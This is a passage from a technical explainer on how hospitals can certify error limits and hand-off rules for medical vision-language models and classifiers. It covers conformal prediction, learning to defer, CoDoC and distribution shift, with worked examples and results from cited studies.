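A hospital can use all its labelled cases to certify a threshold, or use some to improve the confidence score first. The researchers tested the second option by training a new BICR probe on half the local labels and certifying its threshold on the other half. With 1,000 SLAKE labels and a 20% budget, pooled certified coverage rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. On PATH-VQA it rose from zero to 11.4%, but that took 2,500 labels.

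The table gives each model's SLAKE results, averaged over five random draws of the labels. "Threshold" means all the labels went to certification, and "retrained" means half went to the probe.

| Model | Accuracy | 500 labels, threshold | 500 labels, retrained | 1,000 labels, threshold | 1,000 labels, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
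| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 0 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining can backfire when the original score already works well, as it did for Qwen3-VL-8B. With 500 labels, the hospital would use half of them for retraining, leaving fewer to set the threshold, and gain an improvement it hardly needed. With 1,000 labels, the remaining 500 were enough, and retraining gave the better result. When labels are scarce, the hospital can also use a smaller share for the probe. Pooled over the models, using a quarter of 500 labels for the probe certified 14.5% of answers and succeeded in four of the five draws, compared with 9.8% and two draws for an even split.

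Much of what the retrained probe learned did not depend on the image. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the same labels but showed it only the question and its category. This classifier's AUROC on SLAKE was 0.79, against 0.70 for the original BICR probe, presumably because some kinds of question are easier than others. But it certified only 13.3% of answers, about a third of the share certified by the retrained probe, so the retrained probe had learned something more useful about the most confident answers.

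The models did use the images, since replacing the real image with a black one made them lose 61% of the answers they had got right. But retraining didn't fix the weakness described earlier, that the probes give no lower confidence scores to answers that stay the same when the image is replaced. Only P(True) was lower for those answers, by 1.4 percentage points, close to the 1.7-point gap in accuracy. Even that result depends on leaving out Gemma-3-27B, which had only five such answers. A certified threshold limits how many accepted answers are wrong, but it can't be relied on to remove answers that ignore the image.

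### Why several questions about one image are not independent evidence

The calculations so far treat each accepted answer as independent evidence, but answers about the same X-ray can all be wrong together. Suppose a hospital asks 12 questions about each of five X-rays, and the model answers all 60 correctly. If the answers were independent, this would be enough to support a 5% error limit, which needs 59 correct answers without an error. But if the model misreads one X-ray in 20 and gets every question about it wrong, it would still have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of answering all 60 correctly. The result would then be little evidence that its error rate is below 5%.

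*Adapt or Calibrate* shows how large this mistake can be. Its pooled analysis had five answers to each question, one from each model, and the models tended to fail on the same questions. BICR seemed to certify 26.9% of SLAKE when the researchers counted all the answers as independent, but only 6.0% when they counted by question. On new questions, the threshold from counting answers had an average error of 20.9%, which was over the budget, and the threshold from counting questions had 9.1%.

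Questions about one image overlap in the same way, and SLAKE's 2,094 questions concern only 180 images. When the researchers counted by image, none of the original scores certified anything on SLAKE, but the retrained BICR probe certified 30.6%, down from 37.6%. Every SLAKE image also appeared in both halves of the data, so the question-based figures apply to new questions about images already in the data, whereas a hospital needs a rule for new patients.

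A hospital should therefore count each patient as one case. The simplest way is to pick one question at random from each patient and use the ordinary calculation. To use all the questions, it can calculate the share of each patient's accepted answers that are wrong, then put an upper bound on the average of those shares across patients. In the brain MRI study described earlier, 1,206 slices came from 150 glioma patients, so they provide much less evidence than 1,206 independent cases would.

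### Prediction sets that trigger a hand-off

Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a question with listed answers:

1. For each labelled case, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high value means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
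2. Sort these values from low to high. For n cases and a 90% target, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases that is the 90th.
3. For a new case, keep every answer whose own value is no higher than that one.

Suppose the 90th value is 0.70, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the breathless man a probability of 0.62 for effusion, 0.33 for pneumonia and 0.05 for neither, the set is "effusion or pneumonia". A hospital can accept a case when the set contains one answer and hand it off when the set contains several or none.

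On average, the sets contain the right answer in at least 90% of all cases, but not necessarily in 90% of the accepted ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases get a single answer and are accepted, and 90 of those answers are wrong. The other 400 get larger sets, 10 of which lack the right answer. The sets miss the right answer in 100 of the 1,000 cases, which is within the 10% allowed, but the selective risk is 15% (90 of 600).

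Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, found a more extreme case with an image classifier that names organs on CT scans. The classifier was right 93% of the time, so single answers already met the 90% target. A standard method that favours small sets gave more than one answer for only ten of 17,778 images. As a hand-off rule it would have accepted about 1,200 wrong answers. (Its larger sets contained the right organ only six times in ten, though ten images are too few to make much of that.)

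Their alternative tunes the method so that sets of every size come as close as possible to 90% coverage. It gave more than one answer for 7% of the images, and the error rate among the rest fell to 4.2%. This is a useful improvement, but the images were only 28 pixels across, and the tuning doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for each set size.

### StratCP

*Act or Defer*, a paper from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes StratCP, a two-stage method whose error guarantee applies to the accepted cases. The first stage selects patients for whom the hospital can act on the prediction and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong predictions among those selected. The second gives clinicians a prediction set for each remaining patient.

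The first stage computes a p-value for each patient, which is roughly the share of labelled cases that scored at least as high as the patient but had a wrong prediction. The method ranks the patients from lowest to highest p-value and applies a limit that rises down the list. With 20 patients and a 5% budget, for example, the fourth-ranked patient needs a p-value of at most 5% × 4/20, or 1%. The method selects everyone down to the last patient who meets the limit for their rank.

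The patients StratCP defers are harder than average, so prediction sets calibrated on all patients could omit the correct answer too often for them. StratCP therefore calibrates their sets only on labelled cases that it would also have deferred.

In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik tested StratCP with RETFound, which analyses retinal photographs, and UNI, which analyses tissue slides. Neither is a VLM. One task was to predict whether a brain tumour had a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps to determine the diagnosis. With a 5% error budget, 4.6% of the mutation calls StratCP selected were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard conformal rule, which accepts a case when its prediction set contains one label. StratCP doesn't always accept fewer cases to stay within budget. Across 39 eye conditions, it selected 119 patients on average, compared with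 98 for the standard rule, and both kept errors under 5%.

A VLM could use the same method if it scored each answer on a fixed list. The guarantee is weaker than Learn-then-Test's in one respect, because the false discovery rate is an average over many possible labelled samples and groups of patients. A hospital with an unlucky labelled sample could have more than 5% false discoveries for as long as it kept using that sample.

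### The dispute over small samples

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) critique that weakness in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. Researchers often promote conformal prediction because its guarantee holds for a labelled sample of any size. Kladny and colleagues accept the mathematics but argue that the guarantee misleads hospitals. The 90% is an average over many labelled samples, whereas a hospital usually collects one sample and uses it for a long time.

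They tested this with a classifier for nine types of tissue on colon slides. With samples of ten images and a 90% target, 19% of the samples produced sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. This follows from the procedure, because the cut-off with ten cases is the highest of the ten values. It is too low whenever all ten cases come from the easiest 85%, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. With samples of 200, the shortfall had essentially disappeared.

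No published reply appears to name the critique, but there are three answers to it. First, Kladny and colleagues themselves note that their arguments don't generally apply to Learn-then-Test and some related methods. Second, Learn-then-Test's 95% confidence applies to the single threshold that the hospital will use. Third, with ten labelled cases it would certify no threshold at a 20% budget, which is more useful than returning one that may be far off.

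The second answer is to change the conformal method. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) adjusts the cut-off so that the guarantee remains informative for small samples.

Third, critics sometimes judge all of conformal prediction by its simplest method. Jessica Hullman (2024) made this point in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* about earlier sceptics, who had overlooked versions with guarantees for each class or patient group.

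The critique is right about the practice it describes, and a hospital shouldn't rely on a guarantee that averages over samples it will never collect. The hospital can still certify a threshold from local cases, but it will need to label a reasonably large sample of them, because no method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single small sample.

### What a guarantee leaves open

No certificate gives the chance that a particular patient's answer is wrong. Suppose the hospital accepts 750 answers about X-rays, 600 for patients who could stand and 150 for patients X-rayed at the bedside. If the model is wrong on 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, it makes 36 errors, and the selective risk of 4.8% is within a 5% budget. But the breathless man was X-rayed at the bedside, so the chance that his answer is wrong is 20%.

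The hospital can certify a separate threshold for bedside films, but it needs labelled cases from those films to do so. It can't keep dividing patients into smaller groups until each patient has a personal guarantee because, as Hullman notes, no method can guarantee the stated coverage for every individual without assumptions about the data. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* also points out that a 90% guarantee over all patients doesn't ensure 90% coverage within each grade of diabetic eye disease.

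All these guarantees also assume that labelled and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, they would be statistically indistinguishable. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a new way of wording questions can break this assumption, and the hospital must then label new cases and certify again. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five kidney disease models with a 90% target all fell below 30% on patients from a different source.

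## Learning which cases a clinician reads better than the model

A certified threshold limits errors among accepted answers, but it does not guarantee that clinicians do better than the model on the cases handed off. The cost rule for unreviewed acceptance avoided this problem by assuming that clinicians err equally often on every case. If their error rate varies between cases, a hospital may need to hand off different ones.

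### When a confidence threshold hands off the wrong films

Suppose 1,000 chest X-rays fall into four groups of 250, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each group. Clinicians have time to read 500 films. If the model hands off films when its confidence is below 90%, clinicians read the bedside films and the suspected rib fractures. A rule that compares error rates would instead hand off the groups in which clinicians make fewer errors than the model.

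| Group of 250 films | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who answers under the threshold | Who answers under the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear films | 5 (2%) | 10 (4%) | Model | Model |
| Past chest surgery | 20 (8%) | 5 (2%) | Model | Clinician |
| Bedside films | 40 (16%) | 15 (6%) | Clinician | Clinician |
| Suspected rib fractures | 50 (20%) | 60 (24%) | Clinician | Model |
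| Total errors | 115 | 90 | 100 | 75 |

Both rules use 500 readings, but the threshold leads to 100 errors and the comparison rule to 75. The threshold even results in more errors than having clinicians read every case. It fails because it ignores the clinicians' error rates. Clinicians read the surgical cases better because they know the patients' histories, but they are even worse than the model at reading faint fractures. Better confidence scores wouldn't help, because the scores here are already perfectly calibrated.

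The comparison rule has a higher selective risk than the threshold (11% compared with 5%), with 55 errors in the 500 answers it accepts. A hospital with a 5% error limit couldn't accept the model's answers on rib fractures. Sending those films to clinicians as well would meet the limit, but it would take 250 more readings and add ten errors. When neither the model nor a clinician is accurate enough, a CT scan or a second reader may be the better choice.

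### The learning-to-defer objective

A hospital doesn't know these groups and error rates in advance. Learning to defer estimates them from past cases, by training a rule that sends each case to the model or the clinician according to which is likelier to be right. Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which decides whether to hand off. They minimise the errors of the whole team:

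team error = share of cases where (the model answers and is wrong) or (the clinician answers and is wrong)

The best possible rule follows directly:

hand off when P(clinician right | case) ≥ P(model right | case)

If a review costs r and an error costs C, the hospital subtracts r/C from the clinician's probability of being correct before comparing it with the model's. This is the earlier cost rule with a separate clinician error rate for each case.

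A computer can't easily minimise a count of errors, because a small change to a neural network usually leaves every decision unchanged. Researchers then can't tell from the count which way to adjust the network, so they minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that falls as the decisions improve.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "hand off" as one more possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, the network divides a total of 1 among "yes", "no" and "hand off". The loss for each past case is:

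loss = −log(share given to the right answer) − log(share given to "hand off")

The second term applies only if the clinician read that case correctly. Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, and the network gives 0.5 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and 0.3 to "hand off". If the clinician missed it, the loss is 0.69 and training raises only "yes". If the clinician found it, the loss is 1.90 and training raises "hand off" and lowers "no", while "yes" stays at about 0.5.

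Over many similar films, the shares for "yes", "no" and "hand off" settle in proportion to how often each option is right. If 70% of these films show a pneumothorax and clinicians read 90% of all the films correctly, the proportions are 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, which gives shares of 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Hand off" has the largest share, so the clinician reads the film. If clinicians were right only 60% of the time, "yes" would have the largest share and the model would answer. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

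When both parts are trained together, an extra setting can also reduce the weight of cases the clinician gets right, so that a small model uses its limited capacity on the cases where the team needs it.

The researchers tested the method with an image classifier on CheXpert, a collection of about 224,000 chest X-rays, and simulated the radiologist. In the main test, this radiologist was always right when the film showed a support device, such as a tube, and right 70% of the time otherwise. The best AUROC for the classifier and radiologist together, a measure of how well they separated patients with a finding from those without, was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than when the researchers trained the classifier and the estimate of the radiologist's accuracy separately. A rule based on the classifier's confidence alone did worst. Each finding was absent from most films, so the classifier was very confident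 in its "no" answers, and the rule never handed them off, even when the classifier had missed a finding.

The simulation made the problem easier than it would be in a hospital, because the radiologist's skill depended on something visible in the image. In practice, skill may also depend on the patient's history or on how tired the radiologist is.

### How CoDoC uses the model's score

A hospital often can't retrain a commercial model, because the vendor or the regulator requires it to stay fixed. Google's CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, adds a hand-off rule without changing the model. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three items it needs for each past case: the model's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis. It doesn't need the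 images. The procedure is:

1. Fix the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease", and decide how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.
2. At each score, estimate how well the model and the clinicians did on past cases. Smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, so that a few odd cases can't move the boundaries.
3. Subtract one estimate from the other to get the "advantage function", and mark the scores at which clinicians do better.
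4. Use separate past cases to choose the amount of smoothing.
5. For each new patient, hand off the case if the score falls in a marked range, and otherwise accept the model's answer.

Suppose misses and false alarms count equally, and that of 200 past cases with scores near 0.4, the model was right on 150 and clinicians on 170. CoDoC would then hand off new cases with such scores. If the model was right on 198 of 200 cases with scores near 0.05 and clinicians on 192, CoDoC would accept the model's "no" for new cases in that range. Usually, a middle band of scores goes to clinicians. But CoDoC always makes the same choice for two films with the same score, even if one shows a faint fracture and the other a surgical scar that a clinician would recognise.

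The best-known results come from UK breast screening, where two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle the case. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) applied CoDoC to the records of 25,856 women screened between 2012 and 2015. They reported 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same false-negative rate, and 66% less work for clinicians, from 2.1 readings per case to 0.7. Their specificity figures imply a smaller reduction in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% of women without cancer to 3.1%.

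The model was an image classifier, and the study was a simulation on old records. It did not show that a working clinic would get the same result.

CoDoC also doesn't help every model. The researchers tried it with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Bangladesh. It cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three products but gave no gain for the two most accurate. Even when the researchers allowed the rule up to ten separate hand-off bands and fitted it to the test cases, it barely improved on using those two products without hand-offs. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before building anything, because if a rule fitted to the right answers can't beat the model, no other rule based on that score will.

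### Handing off with the model's advice

Relying on either the model or the clinician alone can waste information that only the other has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with a task in which each sees a different clue. In a simple version, four diagnoses are equally common. The X-ray narrows them to two, and the patient's history independently narrows them to another two, with only the correct diagnosis in both pairs. The model sees only the X-ray and the doctor knows only the history, so each is right half the time. A rule that picked the correct answer whenever either of them gave it would be right 75% of the time, whereas someone with both clues would always be right.

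One response is to pass the model's reasoning to the clinician along with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2024) call this guided deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Their language model checks written reports of spinal MRI scans, not the images, for narrowing around the nerves. When it hands off a case, it gives its main reason for the diagnosis, its main reason against it, and a probability.

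In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. They answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. But the design couldn't correct mistakes that the person and the model shared. The system also chose which cases to hand off by the model's uncertainty alone, so it could fail in the same way as the threshold in the rib-fracture example.

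*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses a learned rule to decide whether to include the advice. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without help from an AI tool, which gave a probability for each of 14 findings.

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI tool alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with the tool's advice | 92.3% |
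| Learned rule: tool or radiologists | 92.0% |
| Learned rule: tool, radiologists, or radiologists with advice | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer did not improve results on these real readings. The three-way rule did much better and handed off 38% of cases. A network trained with a formal learning-to-defer loss reached 94.4% at best, and a network that predicted whether each option would be right did better.

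A version of the three-way rule that received only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. This version treats every film the same way for a given finding, so it amounts to a table of who should answer for each finding. A hospital could make that table by counting past errors. But the result needs repeating on more films, because the two-way rule could also choose by finding, yet oddly gained nothing. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two-way rule overfitted the small dataset. They repeated the experiment on two larger datasets and again found the three-way rule best, but for these they had to simulate both the AI tool and the advised readings.

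A deferral method can also choose how to present the model's advice to the clinician. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out that most deferral theory treats a clinician's answer as fixed, although it can change with what the clinician sees. Their method predicts the outcome of each option, such as accepting the model's answer or handing off with a particular display, and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. The penalty for a review enters only at that last step, so a hospital could raise it on a busy night without retraining. In three tests, including one on recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, the method matched or beat the alternatives.

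### Handing off part of an image

Segmentation models, which outline organs and tumours, often make mistakes at blurred edges but do well elsewhere in the image. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies learning to defer to each pixel, so that a clinician would correct only the doubtful areas. Handing off 4.3% of the pixels to a simulated expert raised the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the prostate from 86.2 to 97.1, where 100 is a perfect match.

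The gains were smaller with outlines that clinicians had drawn, between 0.4 and 6.2 points on five tasks. Some of those gains are probably overstated, because in two of the three collections the reference outline combined the outlines of the same clinicians who served as the experts, which favours handing off. The share of pixels is also a poor measure of time, since a clinician may have to study the whole scan to correct one edge.

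The natural equivalent for a VLM is to hand off a single finding, such as whether the breathless man's X-ray shows a pneumothorax. The table of who answers which question could determine which findings to hand off.

### Choosing among several clinicians

Clinicians differ in skill, so a hospital might want a rule that also chooses who reads the case. The surrogate loss can do this with a separate "hand off" output for each clinician, but each added output reduces the others' shares. Suppose a film certainly shows a pneumothorax and each clinician would be right 90% of the time. With one clinician, the right answer gets a share of 53% and "hand off" gets 47%. With ten, the right answer gets 10% and each clinician gets 9%. The right answer still ranks first, but a small estimation error can now put a clinician ahead of it.

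Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that existing losses of this kind fit poorly when experts' skills overlap, underuse rare specialists and get worse as the pool of experts grows. A hospital's only paediatric radiologist might therefore get too few of the children's films. Montreuil and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates the diagnosis separately from each expert's accuracy. The human experts in their experiments were crowd workers who had labelled everyday photographs, so the method still needs to be tested with radiologists.

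More experts don't always improve the result either. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests with simulated experts, the overlap score was 95.2 with one expert, 94.1 with two and 96.9 with five. For films that everyone finds hard, a hospital may prefer to ask several people about the same case. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, builds this into the deferral rule.

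### Enough recorded readings

None of the medical studies described here tested learning to defer with a VLM. Mozannar and Sontag, Dvijotham and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues used models that score a fixed list of findings. Strong and colleagues used a text-only language model, and Tian and colleagues used segmentation models.

A hospital could still try CoDoC's procedure with a VLM by asking it fixed yes-or-no questions, using the token probability of "yes" as the score, and fitting a separate rule for each question. Stated confidence would be a poor substitute for token probability in a model such as Gemma-4-12B, where it is nearly the same whether the model's "yes" is right or wrong.

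The main obstacle is that the hospital needs records of clinicians' readings made without seeing the model's answer, including on films where the model is confident. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that these methods fit their scores on data resembling the cases they will be used on, so another hospital's records may not be suitable.

The number of readings needed depends on how far apart the model's and the clinicians' error rates are. In the four invented groups, if the model and the clinicians err independently, the hospital needs about 200 films from patients with past surgery to have an 80% chance of confirming that clinicians do better on that group (2% errors against the model's 8%). For the same chance of confirming that the model does better on rib fractures (20% errors against the clinicians' 24%), it needs about 1,700. A wrong choice matters less when the error rates are close.

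Dvijotham and Cemgil say that CoDoC typically needs only a few hundred examples. That may be enough to fit a rule, but rarely enough to show that it is safe for an uncommon disease. Their UK rule used 60,755 past cases, including 1,198 cancers. In one US dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' 96.7% sensitivity and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but the test cases included only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

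Software can fill some gaps in the records. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on everyday photographs, with human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000. They trained a model to predict where people would err and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. The human-AI team was then right on 96.3% of images, compared with 95.1% under a rule that compared separate confidence estimates. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, 2025) also handles missing readings and lets the user control how much work each expert gets.

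Once the abstention rule is in use, clinicians stop reading the films it leaves to the model, which creates new gaps in the data. The hospital should keep sending clinicians a random sample of these, because otherwise it can't update its estimate of whether clinicians or the model read those films better.

### Stable skill and a reliable diagnosis

A learned rule relies on clinicians continuing to read as they did in the records. Staff turnover may be manageable, though. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on UK readers whose work was not used to build the rule, and it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader. For a newcomer with unusual strengths, *L2D-Pop*, a method described in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), infers a hand-off rule from a small set of that person's past decisions.

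The effect of the hand-off itself may be harder to account for. Clinicians who used to read every film would now read mostly difficult ones, and they may answer differently when they know the system has handed off a case. Readings made before the system was introduced can't show the effect of either change.

Finally, the method needs a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the clinician being evaluated. If the radiologist's own reading is used as the correct answer, the radiologist is always scored as correct and the rule learns to hand off every case. CheXpert has a milder form of this problem because its training labels were extracted by software from radiologists' reports.

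The UK study used biopsies and 39 months of follow-up to determine which women had cancer. This method slightly favours the clinicians. A woman usually has a biopsy because a reader recalled her or symptoms appeared, so a cancer that only the model detected counts as a false alarm unless someone finds it later. The long follow-up reduces this bias because it includes the next routine screen, three years later. For chest X-rays, a hospital could check readings against a CT scan taken soon afterwards or the agreement of several other radiologists. But patients who have a CT scan tend to be sicker or harder to diagnose, so a rule fitted only to them could misjudge whether the clinician or the model reads ordinary X-rays better.

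## Checking the rule on other hospitals, scanners and patient groups

A certified threshold or a learned hand-off rule may stop working when new cases differ from the labelled ones. This difference, called distribution shift, can be in how common a disease is, how the images look or what the labels mean, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### When the disease is more common

Suppose a model sorts X-rays into "normal" and "abnormal", detecting 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clearing 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 patients at an outpatient clinic, where 1% have the disease, and for 10,000 in an emergency department, where 20% do.

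| | Clinic (1%) | Emergency department (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Ill patients called "normal" | 10 | 200 |
| Healthy patients called "normal" | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Error among "normal" answers | 0.11% | 2.7% |
| Error among "abnormal" answers | 92% | 31% |
| Error among all answers | 10% | 10% |

The model and its overall error rate are the same in both places, but a "normal" answer is 24 times as likely to be wrong in the emergency department as at the clinic. At the clinic, the share of "normal" answers that are wrong stays within the 0.29% limit from the earlier screening example. It exceeds that limit anywhere that more than about 2.6% of patients have the disease.

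The calculation is quicker with odds. A "normal" answer multiplies the odds of disease by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which is one-ninth here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 891, and odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 36. If the system hands off some cases, the multiplier is the share of ill patients who get an accepted "normal" answer, divided by the share of healthy patients who do.

This is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity rarely stay fixed. Emergency patients may have larger, more obvious disease, but they are also more likely to have a poor-quality film taken at the bedside.

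### When the images look different

Different scanners, exposure settings and tissue stains can make images of the same patient look different. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier that clears mammograms before a radiologist sees them (*A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*). They used mammograms from one American and one British institution to set a threshold that should keep 99% of cancers in the radiologists' queue. They then applied that threshold to mammograms from a second American institution, which had supplied no training data.

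The classifier cleared 41.6% of mammograms at the first American site and 19.5% at the new one. It cleared none of the 322 cancers that radiologists had found at the new site, so the threshold remained safe but saved less than half as much reading. The researchers adjusted both percentages to match a normal screening population, so a difference in the share of cancers between the sites doesn't explain the drop.

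Image appearance probably played some part, since the classifier did better on one scanner model than on another from the same manufacturer. The classifier also used earlier mammograms when available, and the sites may also have differed in how often they had them.

### When a label means something else

In the same mammography data, the label "interval cancer" has different meanings for the two countries. Pedemonte and colleagues counted interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, for 12 months in the American data and 36 months in the British data, to match the screening intervals. A cancer found 20 months after a clear mammogram therefore counts as an interval cancer in the British data but not in the American data. A hospital that compared the two error rates directly could conclude that the model was worse in Britain when only the counting period differed.

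Chest X-ray labels have a similar problem because many come from written reports, and researchers often treat a finding that the report doesn't mention as absent. If radiologists at one hospital leave out old rib fractures and those at another list them, a model's correct report of an old fracture is counted as a false positive at the first hospital and as correct at the second.

### How well VLM confidence holds up on outside data

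Ideally, a model would be less confident on harder cases. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that MedGemma's stated confidence was instead concentrated at high values on every dataset, regardless of the model's accuracy there. A confidence threshold would therefore accept about as many answers at a difficult site as at an easy one, and more of them would be wrong. After the researchers trained the model to state better-calibrated confidence, it answered fewer questions on the harder datasets.

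*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models on two collections of small images of bowel tissue. Each model named one of nine tissue types and stated its confidence. The first collection had 10,004 images, and the second had 7,180 from different patients.

| | First collection | Second collection |
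|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, accuracy | 40.6% | 35.2% |
| MedGemma-27B, AUROC of confidence | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B, accuracy | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B, AUROC of confidence | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Gemma-3's ranking ability was as good on the new patients as on the old ones, but its selective risk got worse. When the researchers handed off the least confident 15% of images, the accepted answers were right 40.4% of the time in the first collection and 35.6% in the second. The error rate among accepted answers can exceed the error budget even when ranking ability holds steady, because errors have become more common overall.

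MedGemma gave 96% of images the same confidence, so its confidence was almost useless for ranking them. Ranking each image by how often the model had been right in the first collection when it gave the same answer worked much better, even on the second collection. In the earlier brain MRI study, by contrast, which of "yes" and "no" was more reliable changed between populations.

Both models are far too inaccurate to use for this task, even though the test was mild. The two collections share an institution and their creators had already standardised the colours, so images from a new hospital could easily differ more.

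Choosing a calibration method from results at another site also looks unwise. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods, including temperature scaling, on eight models that match an image to a list of written labels rather than write answers. The images were retinal photographs, pathology slides and chest X-rays. Calibration mostly worsened on outside data. The study also ranked the methods at the original site and at the outside one, and measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06. With only seven methods to rank, a single comparison could detect only strong agreement, but an average this close to zero suggests that results at one site are little help in predicting the best method at another.

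Probes may generalize better than stated confidence. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, built a probe that reads a VLM's activations just before the answer, to estimate whether the model can handle the question, and again afterward, to estimate whether the image supports the answer. They fitted the probe on SLAKE and tested it without adjustment on 4,584 questions from six other collections, using versions of Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B that they had trained further. It beat stated confidence on ranking and calibration. These results are averages over the six collections, though, and a given hospital's data will resemble at most one of them.

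These failures may occur because models also learn where an image came from. For *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained models to match chest X-rays with text from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested them on OpenI, an American one. A simple classifier could identify which part of the collection's files an X-ray belonged to from the models' internal representations. If most X-rays from one source show disease, for example, a model could use traces of that source as a shortcut for predicting disease. The shortcut would fail at a hospital whose images carry different traces.

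Their matching test is weaker evidence. The better model ranked the exact text first for about 22 of 15,000 PadChest entries and four of 6,800 OpenI entries, so it barely worked even on familiar data, and the test counted identical reports as misses. Bouaziz and colleagues did not measure calibration or abstention, so a hospital can't use the study to estimate how much worse its hand-off rule would perform.

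### Averages that hide rare conditions

A hospital may also see more of a disease that was rare where the model's developers tested it. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examined how much an average can hide about such diseases. Its five models predicted which of 25 conditions, such as acute kidney failure, each intensive-care patient had. The data came from MIMIC, a public collection from a Boston hospital, and paired each patient's records over time with a frontal chest X-ray. Three of the models combined both kinds of data and two used only one, but none was a VLM.

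The researchers withheld the predictions with the highest entropy and calculated the AUROC on the rest. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. They repeated this at many thresholds and summarised the results.

| Model | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
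| MeTra (both) | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse (both) | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse (both) | 0.739 | 0.705 |

The AUROC fell for all five models when uncertain cases were handed off, although it should have risen because the remaining cases should be easier. MedFuse seemed well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 2.1%, but the error was 49% among patients who had the condition in question. For "other upper respiratory disease", it was 0.7% over all patients and 92% among those who had it. Most patients don't have any given condition, so the model's suitably low probabilities for them dominate the average. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger error among the patients who had them tended to have a lower AUROC after hand-off.

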